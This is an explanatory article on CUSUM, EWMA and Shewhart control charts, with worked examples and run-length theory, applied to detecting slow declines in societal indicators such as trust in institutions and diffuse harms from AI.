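# CUSUM and EWMA control charts for detecting slow decline in societal indicators

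## What is a control chart, and why can a fixed threshold miss a slow decline?

A control chart is a graph of repeated measurements in time order, with a centre line at their usual level and a limit on either side. The limits mark how far readings normally stray when nothing has changed, so a reading outside them is a reason to look for a cause. Factories have used such charts since the 1920s, and health services adopted them later. Two later designs, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart and the EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart, combine many readings, so they can detect changes too small to show in any single reading. That makes them candidates for detecting slow decline in a societal indicator, which is a quantity measured repeatedly as a sign of something that matters.

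Suppose 40% of people in a yearly survey say they trust some institution, and the government will hold a review if the figure drops to 30%. If trust then falls by half a percentage point a year, the underlying level will take 20 years to reach the trigger.

The 30% line is a level threshold, a fixed value that prompts action when a reading crosses it. A survey might fall below 30% a few years early by chance, but for most of two decades nobody has a formal reason to act. Comparing each year with the year before doesn't help much. When the true figure is 40%, a random sample of 1,000 people has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is three times the yearly fall. The survey would therefore show trust rising in about four years out of ten.

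The case is relevant to an argument about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should view AI as normal technology, not as something humanlike, and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that institutions will have to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts" instead of trying to predict or prevent every harm, and say they should have been clearer about the role of resilience in more diffuse risks. This matters for policy because, according to the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a drastic restriction is harder to justify when a less restrictive option, such as investing in resilience, could address the same risk.

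A strategy of noticing harms and correcting them fails if no reading ever prompts a correction. Diffuse harms could easily look like the trust case. For example, a profession might get slightly worse at its work each year, or reviewers might check AI output a little less carefully. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." That leaves plenty of time to adapt, but a decline of half a point a year could also go unnoticed for a long time. Journalists, auditors and voters can notice problems without a formal trigger, but such a slow decline gives them little evidence to point to.

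The government could raise the trigger to 38%, which the falling level would reach in four years, but sampling error would then cause false alarms. If trust held steady at 40%, about one survey in ten would still come in below 38%, and the government would hold an unnecessary review roughly once a decade. The trigger should depend on how much the readings vary when the true level is steady. Telephone engineers faced the same problem a century ago.

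### Ordinary variation and particular causes

In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, asked the reader to write the letter *a* several times and try to make every copy the same. Nobody can, because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and there are other causes that nobody could list. Yet one person's letters stay within a range, and a stranger could tell them from somebody else's. Shewhart called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. This means we can state, roughly, the probability that the next reading will fall within those limits.

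Shewhart called the unknown influences behind such variation "chance causes". Death rates were one of his examples. Nobody can say who will die next year, but in a large and homogeneous population the proportion who die at a given age hardly changes. An investigator can find and remove causes outside this steady background, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material. Shewhart called these "assignable causes". Later writers mostly call the two kinds common and special causes.

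Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001), writing in *The Lancet*, illustrated the difference with six signatures. Five are the lead author's own, all slightly different but recognisably his. The sixth stands out because a co-author forged it. Trying to explain the worst of the five genuine signatures would waste effort, since the same hand and the same process produced them all. Making them more alike would require changing how he writes. The forgery is worth investigating to find what was different that time. An observer can mistake ordinary scatter for the effect of a particular cause, or the effect of a particular cause for ordinary scatter, and no rule can eliminate both mistakes.

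Shewhart's rule was to draw limits, and his book has a good example of what they add to a fixed standard. Bell's inspectors recorded the monthly share of defective items for two products over a year. Apparatus A averaged 1.09% defective, with about 483 items inspected a month. Apparatus B averaged 0.95%, with about 149. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, the standard deviation expected from chance alone is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which comes to 0.47 points for A and 0.79 points for B. The standard deviation of an indicator's ordinary variation goes by the name sigma. Limits three sigma above the average therefore lie at about 2.5% for A and 3.3% for B. The four highest months were these:

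| Product and month | Inspected | Defective | Rate | Upper limit | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, May | 498 | 15 | 3.0% | 2.5% | outside |
| B, February | 99 | 3 | 3.0% | 3.3% | inside |
| A, October | 465 | 13 | 2.8% | 2.5% | outside |
| B, November | 107 | 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% | inside |

The two products have almost the same defect rates, and a fixed standard of, say, 2.5% would have flagged all four months. Shewhart looked for a problem only in A, because the samples in B were so small that three defective items could easily appear in one by chance.

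Shewhart set the limits at three sigma, but he acknowledged that theory could not settle the choice between three and, say, two or four, and that the case for any limit had to rest on evidence that it worked in practice. For about thirty telephone parts, engineers tracked down the causes of readings outside the limits, and the average share of defective items fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% by 1926. He admitted that this evidence was one-sided, because it did not show whether readings inside the limits also had removable causes. A test of an insulating material addressed that question. Researchers took 204 measurements of electrical resistance, averaged them in groups of four, and found several averages outside the limits. After they identified and removed several causes, a new series stayed inside the limits, and considerable further work found no other removable causes. This is a single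 case, though, and it comes from a laboratory where people could take the process apart, which nobody can do with public trust.

A chart of this kind, which judges each reading alone against limits usually set three sigma from the centre line, is a Shewhart chart.

### Estimating a baseline, then monitoring

People use a control chart in two stages, called Phase I and Phase II. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, describe Phase I as a study of past data. The analyst looks for outliers and other oddities in the readings, removes those with an identified cause, and fits a model to the rest. This model provides the baseline, which is the mean and variation that count as normal. In Phase II, the analyst plots each new reading as it arrives and checks it against limits derived from the baseline. The process is "in control" as long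 as readings vary around an unchanged baseline.

For the trust survey, Phase I might mean taking the past fifteen or twenty years of results, dropping a year in which the pollster changed the question, and calculating a mean of 40% and a sigma. Phase II is every survey from then on. If trust was already sliding during the Phase I years, the slide lowers the baseline mean and inflates the sigma, so the limits end up too low and too wide. Updating the baseline later is also risky, since it can follow the decline down.

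Zwetsloot and colleagues add a preparatory phase, for deciding what to measure and whether the measurements are good enough, and a maintenance phase, for checking whether the baseline still fits. They also want a written plan for responding to a signal. A factory can respond by stopping the production line, but public health surveillance usually has no equivalent, so the plan may only call for closer attention.

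### False alarms, delays and run lengths

A false alarm is a signal that occurs when nothing has changed. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the signal. Tighter limits shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

The usual measure for both is the average run length (ARL), the average number of readings before a signal. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, introduced it in 1954. A good chart has a long ARL when nothing has changed, because every signal is then a false alarm, and a short ARL after a change, because the ARL then measures the delay.

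For a Shewhart chart, the average number of readings until a false alarm is easy to calculate if the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each reading has a 0.00135 chance of landing more than three sigma above the mean, and the same chance of landing more than three sigma below it. On a two-sided chart, which has both upper and lower limits, each reading therefore has a probability *p* = 0.0027 of raising a false alarm. The probability that the first false alarm comes at reading *n* is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) × *p*, which gives an average wait of 1/*p*, or about 370 readings. Someone who cares only about falls can drop the upper limit, which raises the average to about 741.

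An average of 370 readings before the first false alarm is about a year of daily data, about 31 years of monthly data, or 370 years of yearly surveys, which is longer than most institutions last. Individual charts vary around that average. Half would raise their first false alarm by reading 257, and about one in twenty would do so within the first 20 readings.

The 0.3% figure also assumes that readings follow a normal distribution. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that Shewhart first justified his limits with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only that no more than about 11% of readings from a stable process fall outside three sigma. Most research papers compare charts at an in-control ARL of 200 or 370, but Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend choosing the ARL by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed change. They cite a study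 of dengue-related mosquito counts that aimed for ten years between false signals, which meant an ARL of 10 for yearly data and 120 for monthly data.

### Change and level

A control chart tests whether a process has changed, while a level threshold tests whether the level is acceptable. People confuse the two, partly because "in control" sounds like praise in ordinary speech.

A result inside the control limits is not necessarily acceptable. Mohammed and colleagues charted mortality in nine neonatal units, where rates ranged from 15% to 28%, and every unit fell inside the limits. They took this to mean that the figures gave no grounds for singling out any unit, and that improvement would require a fundamental change in the underlying process of care. Their chart compared units with one another, while most charts compare one period with the next, but the logic is the same.

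Likewise, if 12% of people trusted an institution during the baseline years and 12% trust it now, the process is in control and the chart gives no signal, possibly for decades, even though many would call that level a disaster. A fall from 75% to 68% would probably trigger a signal, even though the public might still be more trusting than is wise. The acceptable level is a matter for argument and can't be determined from past data. An organisation that worries about both a bad level and a bad trend needs a threshold as well as a chart.

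### From Shewhart to CUSUM and EWMA

Shewhart sketched his first control chart in a one-page memo to his boss in May 1924. He published the idea two years later. *Quality Control Charts* (1926) defines a controlled product as one that varies from period to period by no more than chance causes can explain. His 1931 book covers the idea at length.

His chart uses only the current observation, as Bourazas notes in lecture slides for a course on statistical process control. This is fine for large, abrupt shifts, but it ignores useful information in recent readings. If the mean drops by one sigma and stays there, nearly 98% of readings still fall inside three-sigma limits. Or suppose that five readings in a row are each at least 1.5 sigma low. If nothing had changed, the odds against five given readings all being that low would be more than 700,000 to one, yet a chart with three-sigma limits and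 no extra rules about runs of readings can fail to signal at any of them.

Page addressed this in 1954 with the CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of deviations from the baseline and signals when the total grows too large. In 1959, S. W. Roberts proposed what became the EWMA chart, which tracks a weighted average of all the readings so far, with older readings counting progressively less. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly shown that both charts detect small and moderate shifts faster than a Shewhart chart, which remains better for large shifts and isolated outliers. Industry has been slow to adopt the newer charts. Zwetsloot and colleagues largely agree with a 1997 complaint that most organisations using control charts still use them much as Shewhart proposed.

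## How do CUSUM and EWMA charts work?

CUSUM and EWMA charts both combine old readings with new ones, but they weight the old ones differently. A CUSUM gives old readings full weight until the accumulated evidence for a change falls to zero, then discards them and starts again. An EWMA reduces the weight of every reading a little each period.

One short series will serve for both. Its readings are in sigma units, which means that the analyst has subtracted the baseline mean and divided by sigma. In the trust survey, with a baseline of 40% and a sigma of 1.5 points, a result of 41.8% would become (41.8 − 40)/1.5 = 1.2. The eleven readings are:

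0.3, −0.6, 0.4, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 1.6, 1.1, 0.8, 1.9, 1.4

Suppose the indicator is an error rate, so a rise is bad. The highest reading is 1.9, so a Shewhart chart gives no signal, even though the last eight readings all lie above the baseline.

### The CUSUM as a comparison of two explanations

Page found the CUSUM largely by intuition, but a later derivation explains each part of it. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of methods for detecting changes in a data stream, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) start from two explanations of a reading *x*. Either nothing has changed and *x* comes from a distribution with density f₀, or something has changed and *x* comes from one with density f₁. The likelihood ratio f₁(*x*)/f₀(*x*) measures how much more likely the reading is if something has changed than if nothing has.

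If the change of interest is a rise of one sigma, a reading of 1.2 is about twice as probable after the change as before it. A reading of −0.6 is only a third as probable. For independent readings these ratios multiply, so it is easier to take logarithms and add them up. With a normal distribution the logarithm turns out to be very simple. The density is proportional to exp(−*x*²/2) when the mean is 0 and to exp(−(*x* − δ)²/2) when the mean is δ, which gives

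log(f₁/f₀) = *x*²/2 − (*x* − δ)²/2 = δ(*x* − δ/2)

The δ in front only sets the scale, so the analyst can drop it. Each reading then contributes *x* − δ/2, its distance above the midpoint between the old and new means. The term δ/2 is called the allowance, *k*. To look for a rise of one sigma, the analyst subtracts 0.5 from every reading.

The contributions average −*k* before a change, so their total drifts down, and +*k* after a rise of δ, so the total drifts up. Xie and colleagues show that the expected log-likelihood ratio is negative before a change and positive after it whatever the two distributions are, so the same idea works for data that are far from normally distributed.

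Nobody knows in advance when the change will come, and a plain running total handles that badly. After 20 steady readings it would stand at about −10. If the mean then rose by one sigma, the total would gain only 0.5 a reading and would need about 30 readings to reach +5, when it could have got there from zero in 10. The CUSUM avoids this by measuring the total from its lowest point so far. That amounts to trying every possible starting date for the change and keeping the one that makes the strongest case. In practice the analyst just resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative:

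*C*(*t*) = max(0, *C*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*), with *C*(0) = 0

The chart signals when *C* exceeds the decision limit, *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the eleven readings give:

| Reading | *x* | *x* − 0.5 | Plain running total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
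| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 11 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.2 | **5.6** |

The CUSUM signals at reading 11, when its value is 5.6. The plain total is then 4.2, and subtracting its lowest value, −1.4 at reading 3, gives the same 5.6.

Because δ is 1 here, the sum is a log-likelihood ratio. A value of 5.6 means that readings 4 to 11 are about 270 (e^5.6) times as probable if the mean rose by one sigma as if it stayed the same. This ratio overstates the evidence for a change, because it is calculated from the start date that most favours one, and every new reading is another chance for a high value to occur. Analysts therefore usually choose *h* by how often it would produce false alarms.

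### When the change began, and how large it was

The last zero in the table is at reading 3, so the best estimate is that the rise began with reading 4. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives a formula for the new mean in sigma units, *k* + *C*/*N*, where *N* is the number of readings since the last zero. This gives 0.5 + 5.6/8 = 1.2, the average of readings 4 to 11.

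Both estimates are rough. The chapter's example has fifteen simulated readings with a sigma of 5, and the true mean rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh. A CUSUM with the same *k* and *h* signals at reading 12, but its last zero was at reading 1. A few fairly high early readings lifted the sum, which fell to 0.14 by reading 7 but never returned to zero. Read literally, the last zero puts the start of the change six readings too early. The estimate of the new mean, 55.2, is a little low and averages in six readings from before the change. With a yearly indicator, the dating error would be six years, and someone looking for a cause in the year of the last zero could easily attribute the change to the wrong government.

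### Falls as well as rises

To detect a fall, the analyst keeps a second sum with the sign of *x* reversed:

*D*(*t*) = max(0, *D*(*t* − 1) − *x*(*t*) − *k*)

In the example, this sum is 0.1 at reading 2, where *x* is −0.6, and zero at every other reading. A two-sided CUSUM signals when either sum exceeds *h*. Many programs plot the second sum upside down, below the axis, so that a decline in the indicator looks like a decline on the chart. Someone who cares only about decline can use just *D*.

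### Choosing the allowance

The allowance determines how small a change the chart can reliably detect. If *k* is 0.5 and the mean rises by only 0.3 sigma, each reading contributes −0.2 on average, so the sum still drifts down and the chart signals only after a chance run of high readings. A smaller *k* would catch such a change, but the sum would then fall back more slowly after a chance run, so the analyst has to raise *h* to keep false alarms equally rare.

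Xie and colleagues simulated readings whose mean rose by a tenth of a sigma at reading 500, a change close to the smallest anyone could hope to detect. It was invisible in a plot of the data, but a CUSUM signalled 60 readings later. With a limit half as high, the chart would have raised a false alarm at reading 112. The short delay was lucky, since the average with these settings would be well over 100 readings. Xie and colleagues point out that 60 readings is two months of daily data. In a yearly survey it would be 60 years.

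A smaller *k* is not always better. In *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021) object that much of the research literature assumes every shift, however small, should be detected as fast as possible. They prefer charts designed to detect changes of practical importance. For a societal indicator, someone therefore has to decide what size of decline matters before setting *k*, and that decision is partly political.

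### Starting with a suspicion

A CUSUM normally starts at zero. In 1982, James Lucas and Ronald Crosier suggested starting it at *h*/2, halfway to the limit, when there is reason to expect trouble. For example, a ministry might introduce a reform after a signal and want to know quickly whether it failed. The head start lets the chart signal sooner if the problem persists, and it makes little difference if the process is fine, because the sum soon falls back to zero.

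For *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that the head start cuts the average delay after a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35. It also shortens the average wait for a false alarm from 465 readings to 430. In the eleven-reading series, the head start shortens the delay by only one reading, because the first three readings are low and bring the sum down from 2.5 to 1.1. The sum then climbs to 5.8 at reading 10, above the limit of 5.

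### Yes/no outcomes

Some indicators come as a string of yes/no results. An inspector either catches a faulty item or misses it, for instance. The log-likelihood ratio works here too, with probabilities in place of densities. If the miss rate is *p*₀ normally and *p*₁ after the change, the chart adds one of two weights after each item:

- after a miss, log(*p*₁/*p*₀)
- after a catch, log((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

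The reset at zero and the limit work as before. Suppose the inspector normally misses 10% of faulty items and we worry the rate might double to 20%. A miss then adds log 2 = 0.69, and a catch subtracts 0.12, since log(0.8/0.9) = −0.12, so about six catches cancel one miss. The sum holds steady on average at a miss rate of 14.5%, which plays the same role as *k* does for a normal mean.

The sum starts at zero and rises to 0.69 after a miss. Four catches bring it down to 0.22, a second miss raises it to 0.92, two more catches lower it to 0.68, and a third miss raises it to 1.37. The inspector has missed three of nine items, but the likelihood ratio is only about 4, and an inspector whose skill had not changed would miss three or more of nine about one time in twenty. A sensible limit for the sum would therefore be well above 1.37.

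The analyst can update this chart after every item instead of waiting to calculate a monthly percentage. The arithmetic is the same for data that come in batches. If a batch of 50 items has 8 misses, the sum goes up by 8 × 0.69 − 42 × 0.12, or about 0.6. With 7 misses, it goes down by about 0.2.

A CUSUM detects a change much more slowly when failures are rare. If the miss rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a miss still adds 0.69 to the sum, but each catch now subtracts only 0.01. After the change, the sum rises by an average of 0.004 per item, compared with 0.044 when the rate doubles from 10% to 20%, so building up the same evidence takes about eleven times as many items. Detection is slow for the same reason in any indicator that counts rare disasters. Where some cases are riskier than others, as with hospital patients, the amounts added and subtracted can vary with each case's risk.

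### The EWMA and its limits

An EWMA blends each new reading with the previous average:

*z*(*t*) = λ*x*(*t*) + (1 − λ)*z*(*t* − 1), with *z*(0) = 0

The smoothing weight, λ, lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. Each weight is four-fifths of the previous one, so a reading loses about half its weight every three periods. No reading drops out completely, though after 20 periods its weight is below 0.003.

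To place the limits, the analyst needs to know how much *z* varies when nothing has changed. If the readings are independent and have a variance of 1, the variance of *z* is the sum of the squared weights:

λ²[1 + (1 − λ)² + (1 − λ)⁴ + …] = λ/(2 − λ)

For λ = 0.2, the ratio λ/(2 − λ) is 0.2/1.8 = 1/9, so *z* has a standard deviation of one-third of a sigma, the same as a plain average of nine readings. The limits are *L* of these standard deviations above and below the baseline. *L* is usually a little under 3, and *L* = 2.96 gives limits of ±0.987 sigma.

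These limits strictly apply only to a chart that has been running for some time. At the start *z* varies less, and its variance after *t* readings is λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2*t*)]. The exact limits begin at ±0.59 for the first reading and widen to ±0.98 by the tenth. They help the chart detect problems sooner if those problems were present from the start. In the example they make no difference, so the calculation below uses the simpler fixed limit.

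| Reading | *x* | 0.2 × *x* | 0.8 × previous *z* | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.120 | 0.048 | −0.072 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.080 | −0.058 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.018 | 0.258 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.206 | 0.386 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.140 | 0.309 | 0.449 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.320 | 0.359 | 0.679 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.220 | 0.543 | 0.763 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.611 | 0.771 |
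| 10 | 1.9 | 0.380 | 0.617 | **0.997** |
| 11 | 1.4 | 0.280 | 0.797 | 1.077 |

The EWMA signals at reading 10, when it reaches 0.997. One set of limits covers both directions, so a fall needs no separate calculation.

### What the smoothing weight does

With λ = 1, old readings have no weight at all and the EWMA is a Shewhart chart. As λ gets smaller, the chart averages over more readings and its limits move closer to the baseline. It becomes better at finding small lasting shifts and worse at reacting to large ones. Knoth and colleagues calculated which λ gives the shortest average delay for each size of shift, when the change comes long after the start and false alarms occur every 370 readings on average:

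| Shift (sigma) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best λ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

So choosing λ is much like choosing *k*. In both cases the designer has to decide what size of change to look for.

When an indicator declines steadily, the EWMA trails behind it by a lag that settles at (1 − λ)/λ periods, which is 4 periods for λ = 0.2 and 19 for λ = 0.05. If trust falls by half a point a year, an EWMA with λ = 0.2 will eventually be about 2 points too high. A larger λ shortens the lag but doesn't necessarily detect the decline sooner, because it also widens the control limits. The limits for λ = 0.2 are more than twice as far from the baseline as those for λ = 0.05.

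### Choosing between the two charts

The two charts detect shifts about equally fast. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average delay of 10.4 readings after a one-sigma shift for both charts when each averages 465 readings between false alarms. The EWMA signaled one reading earlier in the series above and two readings earlier in the chapter's simulated data, but this was due to the particular readings. In the series above, the 1.9 at reading 10 pushed the EWMA over its limit because the EWMA gives extra weight to the newest reading, while the CUSUM weights all readings since its last zero equally. If the same readings had come in a different order, the CUSUM could have signaled first.

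The EWMA has a weakness that statisticians call inertia. Suppose a run of low readings had left it at −0.6 after reading 3, when it actually stood at 0.02. The next eight readings would then take it to −0.24, −0.01, 0.13, 0.42, 0.56, 0.61, 0.87 and 0.97. It would not have signalled by reading 11, because the first few readings would only have brought it back to zero. The upper CUSUM would have been at zero after the same run of low readings, because of the reset, and would have signalled at reading 11 as before. An EWMA with these settings is that low only about 4% of the time when nothing has changed, so inertia adds little delay on average. The delay is longer when a decline follows an unusually good spell, such as a slow loss of trust after a popular new government's first year.

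A CUSUM takes longest to detect a shift when it starts from zero. Knoth and colleagues showed this with simulations in which they fixed the first reading anywhere from four standard deviations below the baseline to four above, then raised the mean. A low first reading did not lengthen the CUSUM's delay, though it did lengthen the delay of a hybrid chart that feeds an EWMA into a CUSUM.

An EWMA is easier to interpret because it is in the indicator's own units. A government could plot it on the same graph as the trust survey, with limits at about 38.5% and 41.5%. It also serves as a forecast of the next reading. A CUSUM of 5.6 doesn't correspond to a level of the indicator, so it is harder to explain to a committee. But it gives a rough starting date for the change, and its estimate of the new mean uses only the readings since the CUSUM was last at zero. When the EWMA signals at 0.997, about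 a fifth of its weight is still on the baseline and the first three readings, while the average of readings 4 to 10 is 1.17.

Neither chart is the best tool for a sudden collapse, so analysts often run a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM.

### Newer "memory-based" charts

There are now dozens of newer charts, most with a published table in which they outperform the EWMA or the CUSUM. Some weight the data differently, and others feed one chart's output into another. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues reviewed many of them and concluded that the added complications bring no benefit. They argue that the favourable results come from comparisons with weak competitors, from tests in which the change is already present when monitoring begins, or from both.

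The generally weighted moving average (GWMA) chart is one weak competitor to the EWMA. It adds a second parameter, which changes the EWMA's pattern of weights. In *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts*, Knoth, Woodall and Tercero-Gómez (2021) report at least 66 papers on the method. The original comparison set one version of the GWMA against an EWMA with λ = 0.25. With 500 readings between false alarms, the GWMA took an average of 40.8 readings to detect a shift of half a sigma, and the EWMA took 47.5. But the GWMA had put more weight on older data, which helps any chart detect small shifts. When Knoth and his co-authors lowered λ to 0.152, so that both charts had the same long-run variance, the EWMA needed only 34.6 readings. It was also faster for every other size of shift in their table. The GWMA also has no simple updating formula, so its user has to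 keep every past reading and recalculate the whole average each time.

The double EWMA, which smooths the readings and then smooths the result again, illustrates the problem with testing only changes that are present at start-up. With λ = 0.1, it gives the newest reading a weight of 0.01 and the reading from nine periods earlier a weight of 0.039, nearly four times as much. This does no harm if the change is present from the first reading, because there are no readings from before the change. In that case, the double EWMA and a plain EWMA with λ = 0.05 both take just under five readings to detect a shift of about 1.1 sigma. When the same shift comes after a long steady period, the double EWMA takes 10.3 readings and the plain one 8.4. For a shift twice as large, also after a long steady period, they take 6.3 and 4.0.

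The homogeneously weighted moving average (HWMA) chart has had more defenders. It gives the newest reading a weight of λ and divides the remaining weight equally among all earlier readings. After a hundred readings, a new one therefore counts for very little once the next one arrives. Knoth, Tercero-Gómez and colleagues (2021), in *The impracticality of homogeneously weighted moving average and progressive mean control chart approaches*, found that this chart and the progressive mean chart, which weights all readings equally, do well only when the change occurs at the very start.

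In reply, Riaz, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged in *On Reassessment of the HWMA Chart for Process Monitoring* (2022) that the first HWMA studies had looked only at start-up performance, and they repeated the comparison with later changes. They found that the HWMA still outperformed the EWMA for several sizes of shift at start-up, and reported that it could also do so when the shift came after a delay. Its long-run performance, however, depended on a suitable choice of design parameters. In *Progressive mean as a special case of exponentially weighted moving average* (2022), Abbas and Riaz accepted that the progressive mean chart performs worse for later changes and proposed adding a Shewhart chart to recover the lost performance.

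These replies concede much of the argument, and so does a later review by sympathetic statisticians. In *Homogeneously Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, Malela-Majika, Human and Chatterjee (2024) covered 55 publications on the method and agreed that the EWMA does better in many cases, but asked readers not to overlook the cases where it doesn't. For a shift of a quarter of a sigma and λ = 0.1, the HWMA detected the change faster than the EWMA if the change came before about the 53rd reading, and more slowly if it came later.

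The critics are right to ignore an advantage of 53 readings in a factory that takes readings every hour, because it amounts to a couple of days. In a yearly survey, 53 readings take half a century, so start-up performance matters more for societal indicators than the critics' argument suggests. It is still not a strong reason to adopt a new chart, because lowering λ also makes a plain EWMA faster at start-up. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues compared such an EWMA with the double progressive mean, another of the newer designs. With 200 readings between false alarms, the double progressive mean took 31.7 readings to detect a quarter-sigma shift at start-up, and an EWMA with λ = 0.007 took 30.0. An EWMA with so small a λ is close to a plain average of all readings so far, and it is presumably slower to detect later changes, much as the newer designs are.

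## How fast do the charts detect a change, and how often do they raise false alarms?

The table below gives average run lengths for three charts, first with no change and then after a lasting shift in the mean of the stated number of sigma. The Shewhart chart has three-sigma limits. The CUSUM is two-sided, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. The EWMA has λ = 0.1 and limits at 2.814 times its own standard deviation.

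| Chart | No change | 0.25 sigma | 0.5 sigma | 1 sigma | 2 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 370 | 281 | 155 | 44 | 6.3 |
| CUSUM | 465 | 139 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| EWMA | 500 | 106 | 31 | 10.3 | 4.4 |

The Shewhart and CUSUM figures for steps of up to one sigma come from JMP, a maker of statistical software. The others are standard results. All of them assume independent, normally distributed readings and an exactly known baseline. Societal data often don't meet these assumptions, so real charts will usually do worse.

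The CUSUM and the EWMA detect a one-sigma step about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and they raise fewer false alarms. For a two-sigma step, they are only about two readings faster. The Shewhart chart detects a three-sigma step faster, taking an average of 2.0 readings compared with 2.6 for the CUSUM.

All of the charts are slow to detect a quarter-sigma step. In the trust survey, where sigma is 1.5 points, such a step would be a lasting drop from 40% to about 39.6%, and the EWMA would take about a century to signal it. Few people would want a government to act on so small a drop.

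### Siegmund's approximation

Software usually finds run lengths by solving an integral equation numerically. For the CUSUM, a formula by the statistician David Siegmund comes close and is easier to interpret. Let δ be the size of the step in sigma, Δ = δ − *k* the average amount each reading adds to the sum, and *b* = *h* + 1.166. Then for a one-sided CUSUM

ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²)

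The formula treats the sum as a continuous random path that cannot go below zero. A real CUSUM moves in jumps and usually overshoots its limit, and the extra 1.166 corrects for this.

With *h* = 5, *b* is 6.166. If nothing has changed, Δ = −0.5 and the formula gives (e^6.166 − 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 readings between false alarms. After a one-sigma rise, Δ = +0.5 and it gives (0.002 + 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 10.3 readings to detect the rise. A two-sided CUSUM runs two such sums, so its false alarms come about twice as often, every 469 readings. The table lists 465 readings between false alarms and 10.4 to detection.

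When nothing has changed, the exponential term dominates, so each extra unit of *h* multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7. After a one-sigma step, the exponential term almost vanishes, and each extra unit of *h* adds just two readings to the delay. Published run lengths agree with this. *Package ‘spc’* (Knoth, 2024), a manual for software that calculates run lengths, reprints figures for a two-sided CUSUM with *h* = 4, which averages 168 readings between false alarms and 8.38 readings to detect a one-sigma step. Raising *h* from 4 to 5 therefore multiplies the time between false alarms by 2.8 and adds two readings to the delay.

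### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

This tradeoff between false alarms and delay is close to the best that any method can achieve. In 1971, Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, formalized the problem as finding the procedure with the shortest worst-case delay among all those that average at least γ readings before a false alarm. The worst case combines the least favorable date for the change with the least favorable readings before it. For an EWMA that monitors for a fall, for instance, a run of high readings just before the fall begins would be unfavorable.

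Lorden proved that the CUSUM is optimal by this criterion in the limit, as γ becomes very large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal (reviewed in Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*). The CUSUM's expected delay is longest when past readings have left the sum at zero, so its worst-case delay is the average run length from a fresh start, about 10 readings in the example.

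In Lorden's argument, described by Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) in *Beyond boundaries*, a new test starts at every reading. Each test adds up log-likelihood ratios from its own starting date and signals if its total reaches log γ. If nothing has changed, each test has at most a 1/γ probability of ever signaling. Lorden showed that the first false alarm from any of the tests therefore takes at least γ readings on average.

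A CUSUM amounts to running a test from every starting date and signaling as soon as any of them does. After a change, the test that began at the change gains an average of *I* per reading, so it takes about (log γ)/*I* readings to signal, and the CUSUM signals no later than that test. Lorden also showed that no procedure with equally rare false alarms can have a much shorter worst-case delay.

The quantity *I* is the information per reading, known formally as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a normal mean that moves by δ sigma, it equals δ²/2. This gives a simple rule:

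delay ≈ log γ / *I* = 2 log γ / δ²

Halving the step leaves a quarter of the information in each reading, so it should roughly quadruple the delay. In the table, the delay for the CUSUM with *k* fixed at 0.5 rises from 10.4 to 38 to 139 readings as the step halves twice, a factor of about 3.7 each time.

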